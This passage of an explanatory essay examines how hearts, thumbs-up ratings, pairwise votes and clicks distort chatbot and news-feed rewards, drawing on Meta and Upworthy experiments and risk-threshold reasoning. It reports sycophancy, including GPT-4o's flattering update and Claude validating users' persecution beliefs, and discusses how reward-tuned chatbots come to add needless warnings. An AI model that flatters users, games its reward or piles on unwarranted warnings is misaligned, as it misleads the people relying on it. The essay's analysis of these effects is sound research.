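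People often end a chat with a heart, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Tuning raised the share of chatbot messages containing "bye" from 0.72% to 2.0% at the lower weight and 2.8% at the higher one. The more heavily tuned version sometimes signed off, with phrases such as "bye, sending love!", when the user wasn't leaving. In one conversation it repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Both tuned versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

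The models that drew more hearts did worse on other measures. Their average score fell by about 4% at the lower weight and 16% at the higher one on the helpfulness reward model, which Meta had trained on expert annotators' pairwise votes. The rate of safety violations rose from 11.4% to nearly 13% at both weights, as one might expect when the classifier gives valid refusals lower scores. The classifier was also poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and the team concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style.

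Because Meta assigned users at random, its experiment shows that training on hearts caused people to send more of them. It doesn't show that the cheerful tone alone was responsible, since the versions also differed in their farewells and questions. A heart expresses affection, and Meta chose it partly because it tended to follow encouraging messages, so rewarding hearts would be expected to make a chatbot affectionate. Hired annotators who compare two answers under written guidelines may favor an affectionate tone much less, and the drop in the helpfulness score suggests that they do.

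### Why user signals misled training

Another team at Meta had a similar experience with the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the underlying model. The main reward came from trained annotators who ranked pairs of answers by how engaging they were. The team also trained classifiers to predict what users would do, such as sending a thumbs-up or continuing the conversation, but decided these were unsuitable as direct rewards.

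Users often skipped the thumbs-up when a character asked a useful clarifying question and gave it to the final answer instead, so the classifiers favored long answers over questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and good-nights are common, so the classifiers learned to reward flattery. The share of positive reactions differed widely between activities such as romantic role-play and making images, so a classifier could predict reactions well by recognising the activity without judging the answer. The classifiers also relied too much on how satisfied the user had sounded earlier in the conversation.

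Only the habit of reacting at the end directly concerns pleasantness. The other faults would distort training even if users had no preference about tone. Nie and colleagues ended up using the predictions of thumbs-up and continued conversation only as extra scores when selecting training examples.

Over the 15 versions, the share of answers with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%, and the share with a preachy tone fell from about 25% to under 18%. Some of this change may not have come from rewards. In one experiment, the team removed all emojis from the text that the reward model scored, so emojis could not affect the reward. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chatbot was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

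The project's stated goal was to increase engagement, and most versions did. So a system tuned to hold people's attention can also become more cheerful. This weakens a simple contrast between clicks and ratings. The important difference may be whether people are reading about strangers in a feed or talking to something that answers them.

In the best-known failure of this kind, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on April 24, 2025, and started withdrawing it four days later because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. The company believed that together these changes weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

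Before the release, a small number of users had tried the update and seemed to like it, while some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it based on the users' response, and later called that the wrong decision. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI did not separate the effect of the thumbs reward from that of the other changes in either account, so the case for blaming user ratings relies on the company's judgement.

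The updated model wasn't always pleasant. OpenAI said it also validated doubts, fueled anger and reinforced negative emotions. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, gives other examples of agreement producing grim material. In some, the chatbot repeatedly confirmed a user's belief that relatives or intelligence services were persecuting them, and in others it called a user's partner toxic or narcissistic. Only 0.076% of conversations had a severe potential to distort someone's view of reality, and sycophantic validation was the most common cause of such distortion. A reward for agreement can therefore increase negative content when the user is frightened or angry.

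### Complaints and praise

In the middle of a conversation, many people criticise chatbots more than they praise them, though the reverse might be expected if ratings favor a pleasant tone. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) found 101 cases of spontaneous feedback in 300 conversations from a public collection, and only 9 were positive. They then used a language model to search the whole collection, and it extracted about 174,000 examples, with about 15 negative ones for every positive one. However, fewer than half of the passages the model flagged in the hand-labelled sample matched a human's labels.

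The researchers point out that correcting a chatbot can get the user a better answer, while thanking it achieves little. They also defined negative feedback broadly. Of the 92 negative cases they labelled by hand, 37 were repeated or reworded requests and 24 were requests for clarification. Users told the chatbot it was wrong in only 31 cases, about three times the number of cases of praise.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) studied a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations and found the opposite pattern, with more satisfaction than dissatisfaction. By mid-2025, positive follow-up messages were more than four times as common as negative ones, according to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025). The ratio was 7 to 1 in conversations where people were expressing themselves, and lowest for multimedia and technical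 help. No single ratio of complaints to praise holds for all chatbots. The ChatGPT figures come from an automated classifier that judged the sentiment of the conversation, which is different from counting corrections, and the earlier collection came from a site where people go to test models.

People who set out to teach a machine seem more generous. In *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025) asked 14 people to judge recordings of a robot moving a toy. Half the recordings showed failures, yet people gave 1.71 positive responses for each negative one, and 2.65 when the robot had a cuter face. With so few participants, the difference between the faces could be due to chance. Eggers and colleagues also cite an experiment by Knox and Stone in which 17% of participants kept rewarding a program that was playing Tetris very badly.

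Whether complaints push a reward toward grim content or away from it depends on what people complain about, not just on how many complaints there are. A request to fix a formula is a negative verdict, but it may have nothing to do with how cheerful the answer was. Most of the cases that Don-Yehiya and colleagues found were attempts to get a request understood.

Some evidence suggests that a negative verdict is more informative about an answer than a positive one. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) had crowdworkers judge messages from an earlier Meta chatbot. Compared with other messages, they were more likely to call a message "good" if users had liked it, and much less likely if users had disliked it. Praise can also be misleading, since Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that users sometimes praised a chatbot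 for going along with a request it should have refused.

Meta's figures on returning users are less clear. When the share of thumbs-down reactions was ten percentage points higher, the odds of returning were lower. On a logarithmic scale, that fall was about one and a half times as large as the rise that went with ten points more thumbs-up. But the rise for hearts was slightly larger than both of these changes. The comparison also depends on how common each reaction is, because ten points is a much bigger change for a rare reaction. And people who had already decided to leave may have been more willing to complain.

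The clearest advantage of complaints is that they can explain what went wrong. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, asked two language models to revise answers that real users had criticised. The larger model fixed 89% of the problems when it could see the complaint and 70% when it couldn't, while the smaller model fixed 53% and 26%. Another language model judged whether each problem was fixed, and its judgments on these real conversations agreed only weakly with a human's. The improvement also appeared when the researchers planted the errors themselves, and in that test the model's judgments agreed strongly with those of humans.

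That study left out praise, so it doesn't show which kind of feedback is more useful overall. Liu and colleagues trained models on answers revised in response to complaints, and the models improved on short questions but not on long, complex ones. And a thumbs-down leaves out the explanation, so the reward model learns that someone disliked the answer, but not whether the reason was a wrong date or an unwelcome truth.

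### What a randomised change of tone would settle

None of this evidence isolates the effect of tone. Arena measured tone but didn't vary it, Cheng and colleagues varied how much the AI agreed with users, and Meta changed a whole chatbot. A direct test would rewrite one answer in a warm version and a plain version, with the same facts, advice and length. Voters would see the two in random order, without knowing how they differed. If 53% of people truly preferred the warm version, about 2,200 votes from different people would usually be enough to detect that preference.

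If the warm version won about 64% of the time, Arena's figure would look like an effect of tone. A result near 50% would mean that Arena's voters had mostly been rewarding something that accompanied a cheerful tone, such as better answers. Either result is plausible. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes earlier research on warm chatbots as mixed. One study it cites found that people saw less risk in a warmer chatbot but weren't more willing to accept it.

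Rewriting answers would need care because an added line of sympathy might make an answer seem better suited to the reader, and voters could be rewarding that instead of the tone. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) notes that people who think a chatbot is personalised also tend to see it as warm and competent. A separate group could check whether the versions with and without the added line seem equally informative and equally specific to the reader's situation.

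The same experiment could vary whether the answer agrees with the user and whether it gives good or bad news. Suppose someone asks about a business plan with a fatal flaw. If a warm answer that names the flaw does as well with voters as a warm answer that reports a strength in an equally good plan, voters are penalising coldness, and a developer could keep the criticism and soften the wording. If it does worse, they are penalising the bad news itself.

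Researchers could also show other people the opening lines of the same answers and record which answers they click to read in full. This would test whether clicks and ratings favor opposite tones, because the text would be the same and only the type of human response would differ.

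## The case that extra weight on bad news is justified

People may be right to give bad news extra weight. A bad sign is often more informative than a good one, and ignoring a real threat can do far more harm than heeding a false one. If readers and voters are responding to these two facts, a reward learned from them contains useful information, and removing the extra weight would make the system worse.

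### What a rare bad sign reveals

Most meals are safe and most flights land, so a report that all is well adds little information. Information theory measures the information in an event by its surprisal, which is log₂(1/p) bits for an event of probability p. *Information theory and diagnostic reasoning in primary care* explains to doctors that a completely expected finding carries 0 bits and a finding with a 1% probability carries 6.6. By the same formula, learning that a patient doesn't have the 1% finding provides about 0.014 bits.

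The weight a sign deserves depends on how much more likely it is when something is wrong than when nothing is. The exact weight is the logarithm of the ratio of those two probabilities. A sign can therefore be surprising without being useful. A patient's purple coat may be as unusual as a rare rash, but only the rash helps with the diagnosis.

Eissa, Gold and colleagues (2022), in *Suboptimal human inference can invert the bias-variance trade-off*, used a game in which the correct weight can be calculated. Players saw up to ten balls drawn from one of two jars and guessed which jar they came from. In one version, 20% of the balls in the first jar and 10% in the second were, say, red, and the rest were blue. A red ball is twice as likely to come from the first jar as from the second, while a blue ball is only slightly more likely to come from the second. On a logarithmic scale, a red ball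 should count 5.9 times as much as a blue one, so two red balls and eight blue ones point to the first jar.

Two faults can outweigh eight passed checks without any negativity bias if each fault is more informative than each pass. Unkelbach, Koch and Alves (2021) make a similar argument about impressions of other people in *Explaining Negativity Dominance without Processing Bias*, where they note that negative information is less frequent and more diverse than positive information. By the same argument, good signs should count for more where they are rarer. Rozin and Royzman report this pattern in judgements of ability, where outstanding achievements are rare and people give them extra weight. For example, one brilliant chess game reveals more about a player than several ordinary losses.

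### When an alarm is worth raising

The argument from unequal costs applies even if good and bad signs are equally informative. Let p be the probability of harm, C_false the cost of a needless warning, and C_miss the harm that a warning would have prevented. The expected costs are

warning: (1 − p) × C_false

staying silent: p × C_miss

Warning is the cheaper choice when p × C_miss is larger than (1 − p) × C_false, which rearranges to

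p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold for warning is a probability of 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. Above that, warning does less expected harm than staying silent. About 99 of every 100 warnings given just above the threshold will be false, but giving them is still the right policy.

In *The smoke detector principle*, Nesse (2018) applies the same reasoning to an animal that hears a noise. The animal loses 100 calories if it runs away and 10,000 if a lion attacks it. When there is a lion, running therefore saves 9,900 calories, which is 99 times what a false alarm wastes, so the animal should run whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%. For noises right at that threshold, 99% of its flights will be false alarms. Nesse applies this figure to all flights, but some noises are much more likely to come from lions, so the overall share of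 false alarms should be lower.

The rule can also favor good news. Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020), in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, describe a bet with a 1% chance of winning $10,000 and a 99% chance of losing $1. Anyone who can afford to lose the dollar should accept, even though they will nearly always lose it. The rule therefore explains a general bias toward the negative only if threats have lopsided stakes more consistently than opportunities do. Rozin and Royzman give an evolutionary reason to think they do. Death ends any further chance to reproduce, whereas an animal that misses one chance usually gets another.

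When one kind of mistake does more harm than another, that can justify acting cautiously, but it doesn't justify inaccurate beliefs. In an example from Efferson and colleagues, a woman in a forest sees something long, dark and thin. She can tread carefully while believing, correctly, that it is probably a stick. Similarly, a chatbot can tell someone that a mole is probably harmless and that they should see a doctor if it changes. The greater harm of missing a cancer justifies rewarding that advice, but not rewarding a claim that the mole is probably cancer.

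### Belief in hazards

People seem to find hazards more believable than benefits. For *Negatively-Biased Credulity and the Cultural Evolution of Beliefs*, Fessler, Pisor and Navarrete (2014) wrote each of ten facts in two ways, one emphasising a danger and the other a benefit. For instance, a statement that 3% of hikers on a trail get hurt contains the same information as a statement that 97% enjoy it unharmed. The researchers told 202 American volunteers that the statements came from the news, and showed each volunteer only one version of each fact. The volunteers rated how true the statements seemed on a seven-point scale, and the hazard versions averaged 4.74 while the benefit versions averaged 4.34. A second study with 977 people found almost the same gap, 4.59 against 4.16.

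Samore, Fessler and colleagues (2018), in *Electoral fortunes reverse, mindsets do not*, found a gap in the same direction in two further American samples, of 449 and 436 people. Instead of two versions of one fact, they used separate claims, such as that carrots greatly improve eyesight or that kale contains a toxic metal. The scores weighted each belief by how large the hazard or benefit seemed, so part of the gap may have come from hazards seeming larger. The gap was wider among conservatives, which suggests a reward learned from ratings could depend on who the raters are.

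Fessler and colleagues defend the extra belief people give to statements about danger as sensible, because ignoring a real danger usually does more harm than heeding a false warning. They add that a statement about danger works as a warning and one about benefits as a tip, so listeners can reasonably treat them differently even when the facts match. This may justify acting on the warning, but not rating it as more likely to be true, which is what the participants did.

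### The competence of people who warn

*Threat-Related Information Suggests Competence* (Boyer and Parren, 2015) tested whether mentioning a danger makes someone look knowledgeable. Americans recruited online read two product descriptions side by side and chose the writer who seemed more competent. The descriptions were nearly identical, but one mentioned a danger, such as leeches on an Amazon trek, where the other had a harmless sentence.

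| Description | Chose the author who warned | Chose the other author | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon trek | 73.0% | 21.6% | 5.4% |
| Computer program | 68.5% | 26.1% | 5.4% |
| Recipe | 55.9% | 40.5% | 3.6% |

The researchers compared these figures with a one-third chance of picking each option, although hardly anyone chose "don't know". The recipe result came from 111 people and could easily be luck when compared with an even split between the two authors.

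A second study replaced the harmless sentence with one that was negative but not threatening, such as a complaint that the program's manual was too complex. Between 60% and 73% of participants still chose the author who mentioned a danger, so the preference was for warnings rather than negativity in general. The preference disappeared when both descriptions seemed about equally dangerous.

People also showed this preference only when they could compare the two descriptions. When they rated the usefulness of one description at a time, first ratings averaged 5.4 out of 7 for the description that mentioned the danger and 5.5 for the one that didn't. The description that mentioned the danger got higher ratings when people had already read the other one. In a final study, people again judged the author who gave the warning to be more competent, but also less pleasant.

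### How this could reward needless warnings

Pairwise votes put two answers side by side, as in the comparisons where Boyer and Parren found their effect. If people voted for chatbot answers the way these participants chose the more competent author, the answer with a warning would get 77% of the votes on the trek and 58% on the recipe, excluding "don't know" responses. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, those shares correspond to reward leads of about 1.2 and 0.3. Even the smaller lead would have a large effect under strong optimisation. A model that initially added a warning to half its answers would add one to 96% after tuning at β = 0.1.

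People tend to believe claims about hazards, so raters who judge accuracy without checking the facts may find an invented danger slightly more credible than an invented benefit. If so, the reward model will learn to score the invented danger higher.

Someone who follows a bad tip finds out that it doesn't work, but someone who follows a needless warning may never learn that it was needless, because they avoid the supposed danger. Boyer and Parren speculate that people who spread false warnings may keep their good reputation for this reason.

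These experiments didn't involve chatbots, and a vote depends on more than apparent competence. Warnings also made writers seem less pleasant, which would count against an answer that includes them, particularly when people give a heart or a thumbs-up to a single answer. The same chatbot could therefore learn to add warnings if trained on pairwise votes and to omit them if trained on hearts. Some of the warnings in the experiments were also useful. A person installing a program would want to know that pressing the wrong key could damage the disk, so choosing the writer who mentions it may be good judgement.

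### From one person's vigilance to a system's output

Under the threshold rule, a hundred warnings are as justified as one if each concerns a danger above the threshold and the burdens of separate warnings simply add up. The rule leads to a different result for a system that supplies alarming material all day, because the probabilities and burdens change.

The probability of harm to the reader is often tiny, because a feed can collect frightening events from the whole world, whereas a person who hears a noise nearby is where the danger would be. C_miss is also smaller when the reader can do nothing about the danger, since it includes only the harm that a warning could prevent.

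Repeated false alarms may also lead people to ignore warnings. Suppose a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm when everyone acts on warnings, and a false alarm does harm mainly by interrupting everyone. If only one person in ten still acts, a warning prevents a tenth as much harm. The ratio falls to 9.9, and the probability of danger needed to justify a warning rises from 1% to about 9%.

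False alarms may also burden people other than those the alarm protects. According to Freakonomics' *The Hidden Cost of False Alarms* (2012), between 94% and 99% of burglar-alarm calls are false, and they make up 10% to 20% of all calls to police. If 94% are false, answering them is worthwhile only if missing a burglary is at least about 16 times as bad as a wasted trip. If 99% are false, it must be at least 99 times as bad. The owner of a sensitive alarm gets the protection, but the police make the trips. The incentive to limit false alarms is even weaker for a feed tuned to increase clicks. A false alarm that gets a click raises the reward, so the ranking can favor a warning however unlikely it is to be true.

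Tump, Wolf and colleagues (2022), in *Avoiding costly mistakes in groups*, simulated groups whose members decided whether a threat was present and, if they waited, could see what others had chosen. The most successful strategies spread over 1,000 generations. When the penalty for a miss was four times that for a false alarm, lone individuals and members of small groups evolved a bias toward alarm. Members of large groups that shared their payoffs did not, because even a small bias set off cascades of false alarms, and large groups detected most threats without one. When each member's payoff depended only on their own decisions, a stronger bias evolved and large groups did worse.

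The largest simulated group had 50 members, and in the main simulations a threat was present half the time. The result may not hold for rare disasters that are thousands of times as harmful as a false alarm. But sharing posts in a feed resembles the copied decisions in the simulations. It may be reasonable for one person to pass a doubtful warning to a friend, but when a thousand people do so, it can look as if each of them independently judged that the warning matters.

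Fessler and colleagues describe another way that alarm could reinforce itself. Hearing about many hazards makes people feel vulnerable, which makes them believe the next report more easily, even if the world is no more dangerous. They didn't test this loop, but they found that hazards appeared about three times as often as benefits in 220 popular urban legends. That fits the idea, though frightening stories may just be more entertaining.

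Tuning can also make warnings less informative. Suppose 1% of questions involve a real danger, and a chatbot warns in 90% of those cases and in 5% of safe ones. About 15% of its warnings then involve a real danger. If tuning makes it warn in 99% of dangerous cases and half of safe ones, only about 2% of its warnings do. The chatbot misses fewer dangers, but its users can no longer tell which warnings to take seriously.

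### The defenders' replies

Defenders can accept all this about feeds and still argue that a chatbot's warnings deserve extra weight. The user has asked about their own situation and can usually act on the answer. An extra sentence takes a few seconds to read, while an overlooked drug interaction may put someone in hospital. A warning could therefore be worth including even when the chance that it applies is far below 1%.

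Defenders of the extra weight can also argue that votes understate the value of warnings. People vote within seconds or minutes of reading, long before a missing warning does any harm, and someone harmed later may never connect the harm with the answer. So votes leave out the harm from missing warnings as well as the harm from false alarms. If raters also favor a pleasant tone, the learned reward could give warnings too little weight. Clicks have a similar gap because they record attention, not whether a warning proved true or useful. Defenders can reply that attention is still somewhat informative, because people are more likely to look up dangers that could affect them.

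The best practical suggestion from people who defend the extra weight is to improve warnings instead of giving them less weight. Nesse notes that better information allows fewer false alarms with no loss of safety. A chatbot that asks which medicines someone takes can drop most of its warnings about drug interactions and keep the one that applies. Penalising all negative content could remove the relevant warning too. Nesse makes a similar point about coughs. Doctors can often suppress a cough safely because the body's response is stronger than it needs to be, but suppressing it too much after surgery can lead to pneumonia.

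### Measuring the justified weight

The jar game could test whether people give bad signs more weight than the information in them justifies. Researchers would tell one group that red balls are contaminated samples and another that they are winning tickets, keeping the proportions and the payment for a correct guess the same. People in both groups should then give a red ball the same weight. If they gave it more weight when it meant contamination, that would be a negativity bias, because rarity and the payoffs for guessing would not differ between the groups.

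Researchers could estimate the threshold that voters apply to AI answers. They would collect questions with known probabilities of harm, from perhaps 0.01% to 20%, and write two answers to each, one with a warning and one with a neutral sentence of the same length in its place. The voters' threshold, p*, is the probability at which the two answers split the votes evenly. It implies that voters treat a miss as (1 − p*)/p* times as bad as a false alarm. If the votes split evenly at 0.1%, the implied ratio is 999, and researchers can compare that with how many times worse the harm actually is than an unnecessary precaution.

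A threshold could be in the wrong place for several reasons. *When Should the Fire Alarm Go Off* lists mistakes about the relative harms of misses and false alarms, about how common the event is, and about how the warning signs vary with and without it. Telling half the voters the true probability would help separate these causes. If their threshold moved to the right place, the voters who weren't told had misjudged the danger. If it stayed too low, the informed voters were probably giving too much weight to misses. If voters who saw the probabilities favored the warning as often at 0.01% as at 20%, with similar stakes, they would be rewarding warnings regardless of the danger.

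## Whether negative wording reliably wins clicks and shares

News websites often show different visitors different headlines for the same story and count the clicks, which comes close to isolating the effect of wording. At the American website Upworthy, headlines with more negative words got slightly more clicks. But a much larger collection of tests, from 398 news platforms, shows no average effect. People seem to share links to negative articles more often, but the evidence comes from comparing different stories, so the subject may matter more than the wording.

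### The Upworthy trials

Upworthy launched in 2012 and at its peak reached more people than *The New York Times*. Its editors often had to propose 25 headlines for a story, and the site tested the most promising ones on visitors. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analysed these tests from January 2013 to April 2015. They started with only part of the archive and received a second, separate part after committing to their hypotheses and methods, so they couldn't pick an analysis to suit the results.

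This second batch contained 22,743 trials. Many tested only pictures, so the team dropped every trial with a single headline, which left 12,448 trials and 53,699 headlines. These headlines received over 205 million views and about 2.8 million clicks, with an average click-through rate of 1.39%.

Robertson and colleagues counted positive and negative words with a standard dictionary and estimated how the click-through rate varied with these counts, adjusting for the headline's length and complexity and for how long Upworthy had existed. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes, so starting from a rate of 1.39%, an extra negative word adds about three clicks per 10,000 views and an extra positive word removes about one.

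The length of a headline affected clicks more than its tone. Increasing length by one standard deviation raised the odds of a click by about 4%, compared with 1.5% for the same increase in the proportion of negative words. The effect of negative words was strongest in stories about government and the economy.

Strong optimisation could still turn a 2.3% bonus into a large difference in what a system writes, as in the earlier example of a 2% advantage.

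Upworthy randomized which headline each visitor saw, but its editors chose the wording. In one trial, one headline asked readers to imagine being raped at work and having their boss try to silence them, and the other asked people who support the troops to sacrifice 12 minutes. Their click-through rates were 0.92% and 0.21%. The first headline is much grimmer, but it also tells readers more about the story, which may explain some of the gap. Over thousands of trials, such differences cancel out only if negative headlines are, on average, no more specific or intriguing than positive ones.

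Pictures could also confound the results. *The Upworthy Research Archive*, which describes how the site ran its tests, explains that editors combined headlines and images into "packages" and seldom tested every combination, so a negative headline might have had a better picture. Robertson and colleagues repeated their analysis without the trials that varied images and got nearly the same results.

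### Sadness, joy, fear and anger

The team also counted words associated with four emotions. They had predicted that sadness, fear and anger would increase clicks and that joy would reduce them.

| Emotion | Change in the odds of a click for one standard deviation more |
|---|---|
| Sadness | +0.7% |
| Joy | −0.9% |
| Fear | −0.7% |
| Anger | No clear effect |

Upworthy's visitors were slightly less likely to click on a headline with more fear words, which does not fit well with the idea that people click because they are alert to threats. By contrast, people in Boyer and Parren's experiments thought that writers who mentioned a danger were more competent. A reward learned from Upworthy's clicks would include a small penalty for fear words.

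However, fear words are a poor measure of whether a story concerns a danger to the reader, since a headline about a stranger's nightmare could contain several and a recall notice for a faulty car seat might contain none. Upworthy was also unlikely to publish safety warnings. The result counts against a general preference for frightening language, but it doesn't show that people ignore dangers they could do something about.

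For anger, the 99% confidence interval ran from about −0.3% to +0.2%. That rules out a large effect, but the researchers called the result inconclusive because they had decided in advance to treat only effects within 0.1% of zero as negligible. In a more exploratory analysis, outrage and disapproval, which they treated as mixtures of basic emotions, were associated with more clicks. Headlines with more moral words got fewer clicks, and negative words increased their clicks less.

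Robertson and colleagues suggest that fear and anger may matter more for sharing than for clicking. Other people see what someone shares, but a click is private, so it may show what a person wants to read but not what they want others to see.

### Problems with the archive and the word counts

Of the Upworthy tests in the archive that Matias, Munger and colleagues published, 22% probably weren't properly randomised. In *Author Correction* (2024), they identified 7,004 suspect tests from June 25, 2013 to January 10, 2014. A scholar had alerted them that some headlines had received far more views than others in the same test, which should be rare under random assignment.

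The likely cause was a cache, a service that stores copies of web pages to cope with heavy traffic. Upworthy's software assigned headlines at random, but the cache seems to have shown everyone the same version until its copy expired, then switched to another. If so, one headline might have had mostly morning readers and the other mostly evening readers, and the time of day could explain a difference in clicks. Matias and colleagues advised researchers to omit these tests when studying cause and effect.

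In a separate account, Matias (2024) reported that Robertson and colleagues had repeated their analysis without the suspect tests and obtained nearly identical results. Another team had compared 24,333 pairs of Upworthy headlines and also found that negative emotion words increased clicks, and its results barely changed either. Such small changes are plausible because the fault would mainly have added noise, unless the cache happened to show negative headlines at times when people clicked more.

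The finding about positive words is less secure. Reiss and Roggenkamp (2025), in *A Comment on "Negativity Drives Online News Consumption"*, reproduced both original results, then used two large language models instead of the dictionary to assess each headline's meaning. Negative headlines still got more clicks, but positive headlines no longer got fewer. Word counts can misjudge tone. For example, the second most common "positive" word in the Upworthy headlines was "pretty", which can also mean "fairly", as in "pretty awful".

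In *Response to Replication Report*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2025) said the new analysis increased their confidence that negativity drives news consumption "in the Upworthy archive". That wording is narrower than the title of their original article and fits the evidence better.

### Negative headlines about other groups

Much of the bonus may depend on whom a headline is negative about. Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption*, studied 43,932 Upworthy headlines with about 164 million views. Besides negative language, they looked for identity language, which makes membership of a social group salient. Rasmussen and colleagues found the following increases in the click rate:

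| Headline | Increase in clicks |
|---|---|
| Negative language only | 4.3% |
| Identity language only | 5.9% |
| Both | 9.9% |
| Negativity about an out-group | 14.1% |
| Negativity about an in-group | 1.6% |

An in-group is a group the reader belongs to, and any other group is an out-group. The 4.3% for negative language compares headlines that contain such language with headlines that don't, while the earlier 2.3% is the effect of a single word, so the two figures don't conflict.

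The increase for headlines with both kinds of language is close to the sum of the separate increases, 10.2%, so combining them gives no extra boost on average. But the effect differs greatly between criticism of one's own group and criticism of another. A general sensitivity to bad news can't easily explain this difference, because bad news about one's own group should matter at least as much. Hostility toward other groups, or pleasure in seeing them criticised, would explain it better.

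Tuning would widen this difference. With the logarithm of the click rate as the reward and β = 0.1, a model that started out writing equal numbers of drafts with and without out-group negativity would end up including it 79% of the time, compared with 54% for in-group negativity. A developer who removed negative words generally could miss the much larger reward for attacking other groups.

These results come from the same website as the original study, so they can't show whether readers elsewhere respond in the same way.

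### Results from 398 platforms

*Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online* draws on more than 150,000 randomised headline tests from 398 news platforms around the world. On average, negative headlines had no effect on engagement, but the effect varied greatly between platforms. Differences in what the platforms published or how they were structured did not explain this variation.

An earlier paper, *Anticipating Attention* (Hagar, Diakopoulos and DeWilde, 2021), concluded that any particular way of writing headlines has only a marginal effect. It used 140,918 headline tests that 293 websites ran through the analytics company Chartbeat. The choice of headline can matter a great deal, since in half of the tests the winner's click-through rate was at least 23% above the average for its test. But a model that used hundreds of features of the text, including sentiment, predicted the winners only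 modestly better than simple baselines.

The 23% figure probably overstates the difference between typical headlines. Hagar and colleagues left out tests in which Chartbeat's system hadn't found a clear winner, and these would include most of the near-ties.

Readers can have strong preferences about negative wording even when its average effect on clicks is zero. Suppose negative wording raises clicks by 3% at half of all sites and lowers them by 3% at the other half. A reward learned from all the sites together, without data on where each headline appeared, would give negative wording almost no bonus. If each site tuned its own model at β = 0.02, starting from an equal mix of negative and other drafts, the models would produce negative drafts 81% of the time at the first group of sites and 18% at the second. So whether a learned reward favors negativity may depend on whose clicks the developer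 collects.

Noh and Soroka (2025), in *Negativity Biases Online*, followed about 25,000 users of the news app SmartNews for six months and found lasting differences in how strongly they favored negative news. A system that personalizes its predictions could learn to score negative news higher for some users and lower for others.

### Readers who want to be informed or entertained

*Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online* also reports five preregistered experiments with 8,369 people, which may explain the differences between platforms. When people were looking for credible news, negative language made them suspect manipulation and engage less, even when the topic was important to society. When they were looking for enjoyment, the same language could make a story more appealing.

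Different platforms seem to attract audiences with different goals. If so, the same change of wording could have opposite effects at a financial newspaper and a celebrity site. The experiments didn't support two other explanations, that the content differs between sites or that readers expect a certain style from each site.

The experiments are good evidence that a reader's goal can change the effect of negative wording. The link to the 398 platforms is less direct, because headline tests record clicks but not motives. A survey of readers across many sites would strengthen that link if it showed that negative headlines did worst where the most people said they wanted credible information.

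The abstract also distinguishes negative emotion from negative tone. In political stories, negative emotion increased hostility between partisans, while a negative tone made people who wanted credible news favor their own party less. A single "negativity" score could combine two kinds of language that affect readers differently.

### Reactions and comments on Facebook

Headline tests can't show what people do after seeing a story. Talaga, Batorski and Wojcieszak (2025), in *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement*, examined 6,081,134 Facebook posts that 97 news organisations in the United States and five European countries published between January 2020 and April 2024. They trained a language model to classify the posts as negative or non-negative. A post could be negative because the event was bad, because the journalist described it negatively, or both.

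By one estimate, negative posts got about 15% fewer reactions and 13% fewer comments than other posts. The effect on shares was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Among political posts, negative ones got about 17% fewer reactions and 18% fewer comments.

The raw numbers look quite different:

| Engagement per post | Median, negative | Median, other | Mean, negative | Mean, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
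| Reactions, non-political | 107 | 59 | 614 | 679 |
| Reactions, political | 106 | 104 | 625 | 785 |
| Comments, non-political | 24 | 15 | 135 | 129 |
| Comments, political | 41 | 44 | 203 | 262 |
| Shares, non-political | 7 | 4 | 95 | 81 |
| Shares, political | 10 | 8 | 143 | 120 |

Among non-political posts, the median negative post got nearly twice as many reactions as the median other post, but negative posts had a lower mean. A few posts get enormous numbers of reactions, which raises the mean but barely changes the median, and the posts with the most reactions were more often ones that weren't negative. The modelled figures of 15% and 13% compare means, so these few posts affect them.

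The mix of outlets can also distort the raw numbers. Suppose a large outlet typically gets 100 reactions to a negative post and 120 to any other, while a small outlet gets 20 and 24. If the large outlet publishes most of the negative posts and the small one publishes most of the others, the overall median is about 100 for negative posts and 24 for the rest. Negative posts then seem to get about four times as many reactions, even though they get fewer than other posts at both outlets.

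Talaga and colleagues therefore used a model that accounts for differences between outlets and days. It estimates how people react to a typical post from a typical outlet on a typical day, so an outlet that posts constantly doesn't dominate the result. They also weighted each country equally. This approach suits a question about news outlets in general, but someone studying what most people on Facebook react to would give more weight to the outlets with the largest audiences.

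Even the modelled figures don't measure how much readers like negative posts. They compare total reactions rather than reactions per view, so they would fall if Facebook showed negative posts to fewer people. The totals also combine likes and hearts with sad and angry faces. Negative posts might get fewer hearts and more angry faces, and a platform can give different responses very different weights, as X's formula does.

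As in the headline tests, the effects differed between outlets in size and direction. Talaga and colleagues think this is why earlier studies of a single publisher or country found advantages for negative news that disappear in a broader sample.

### Links to negative articles

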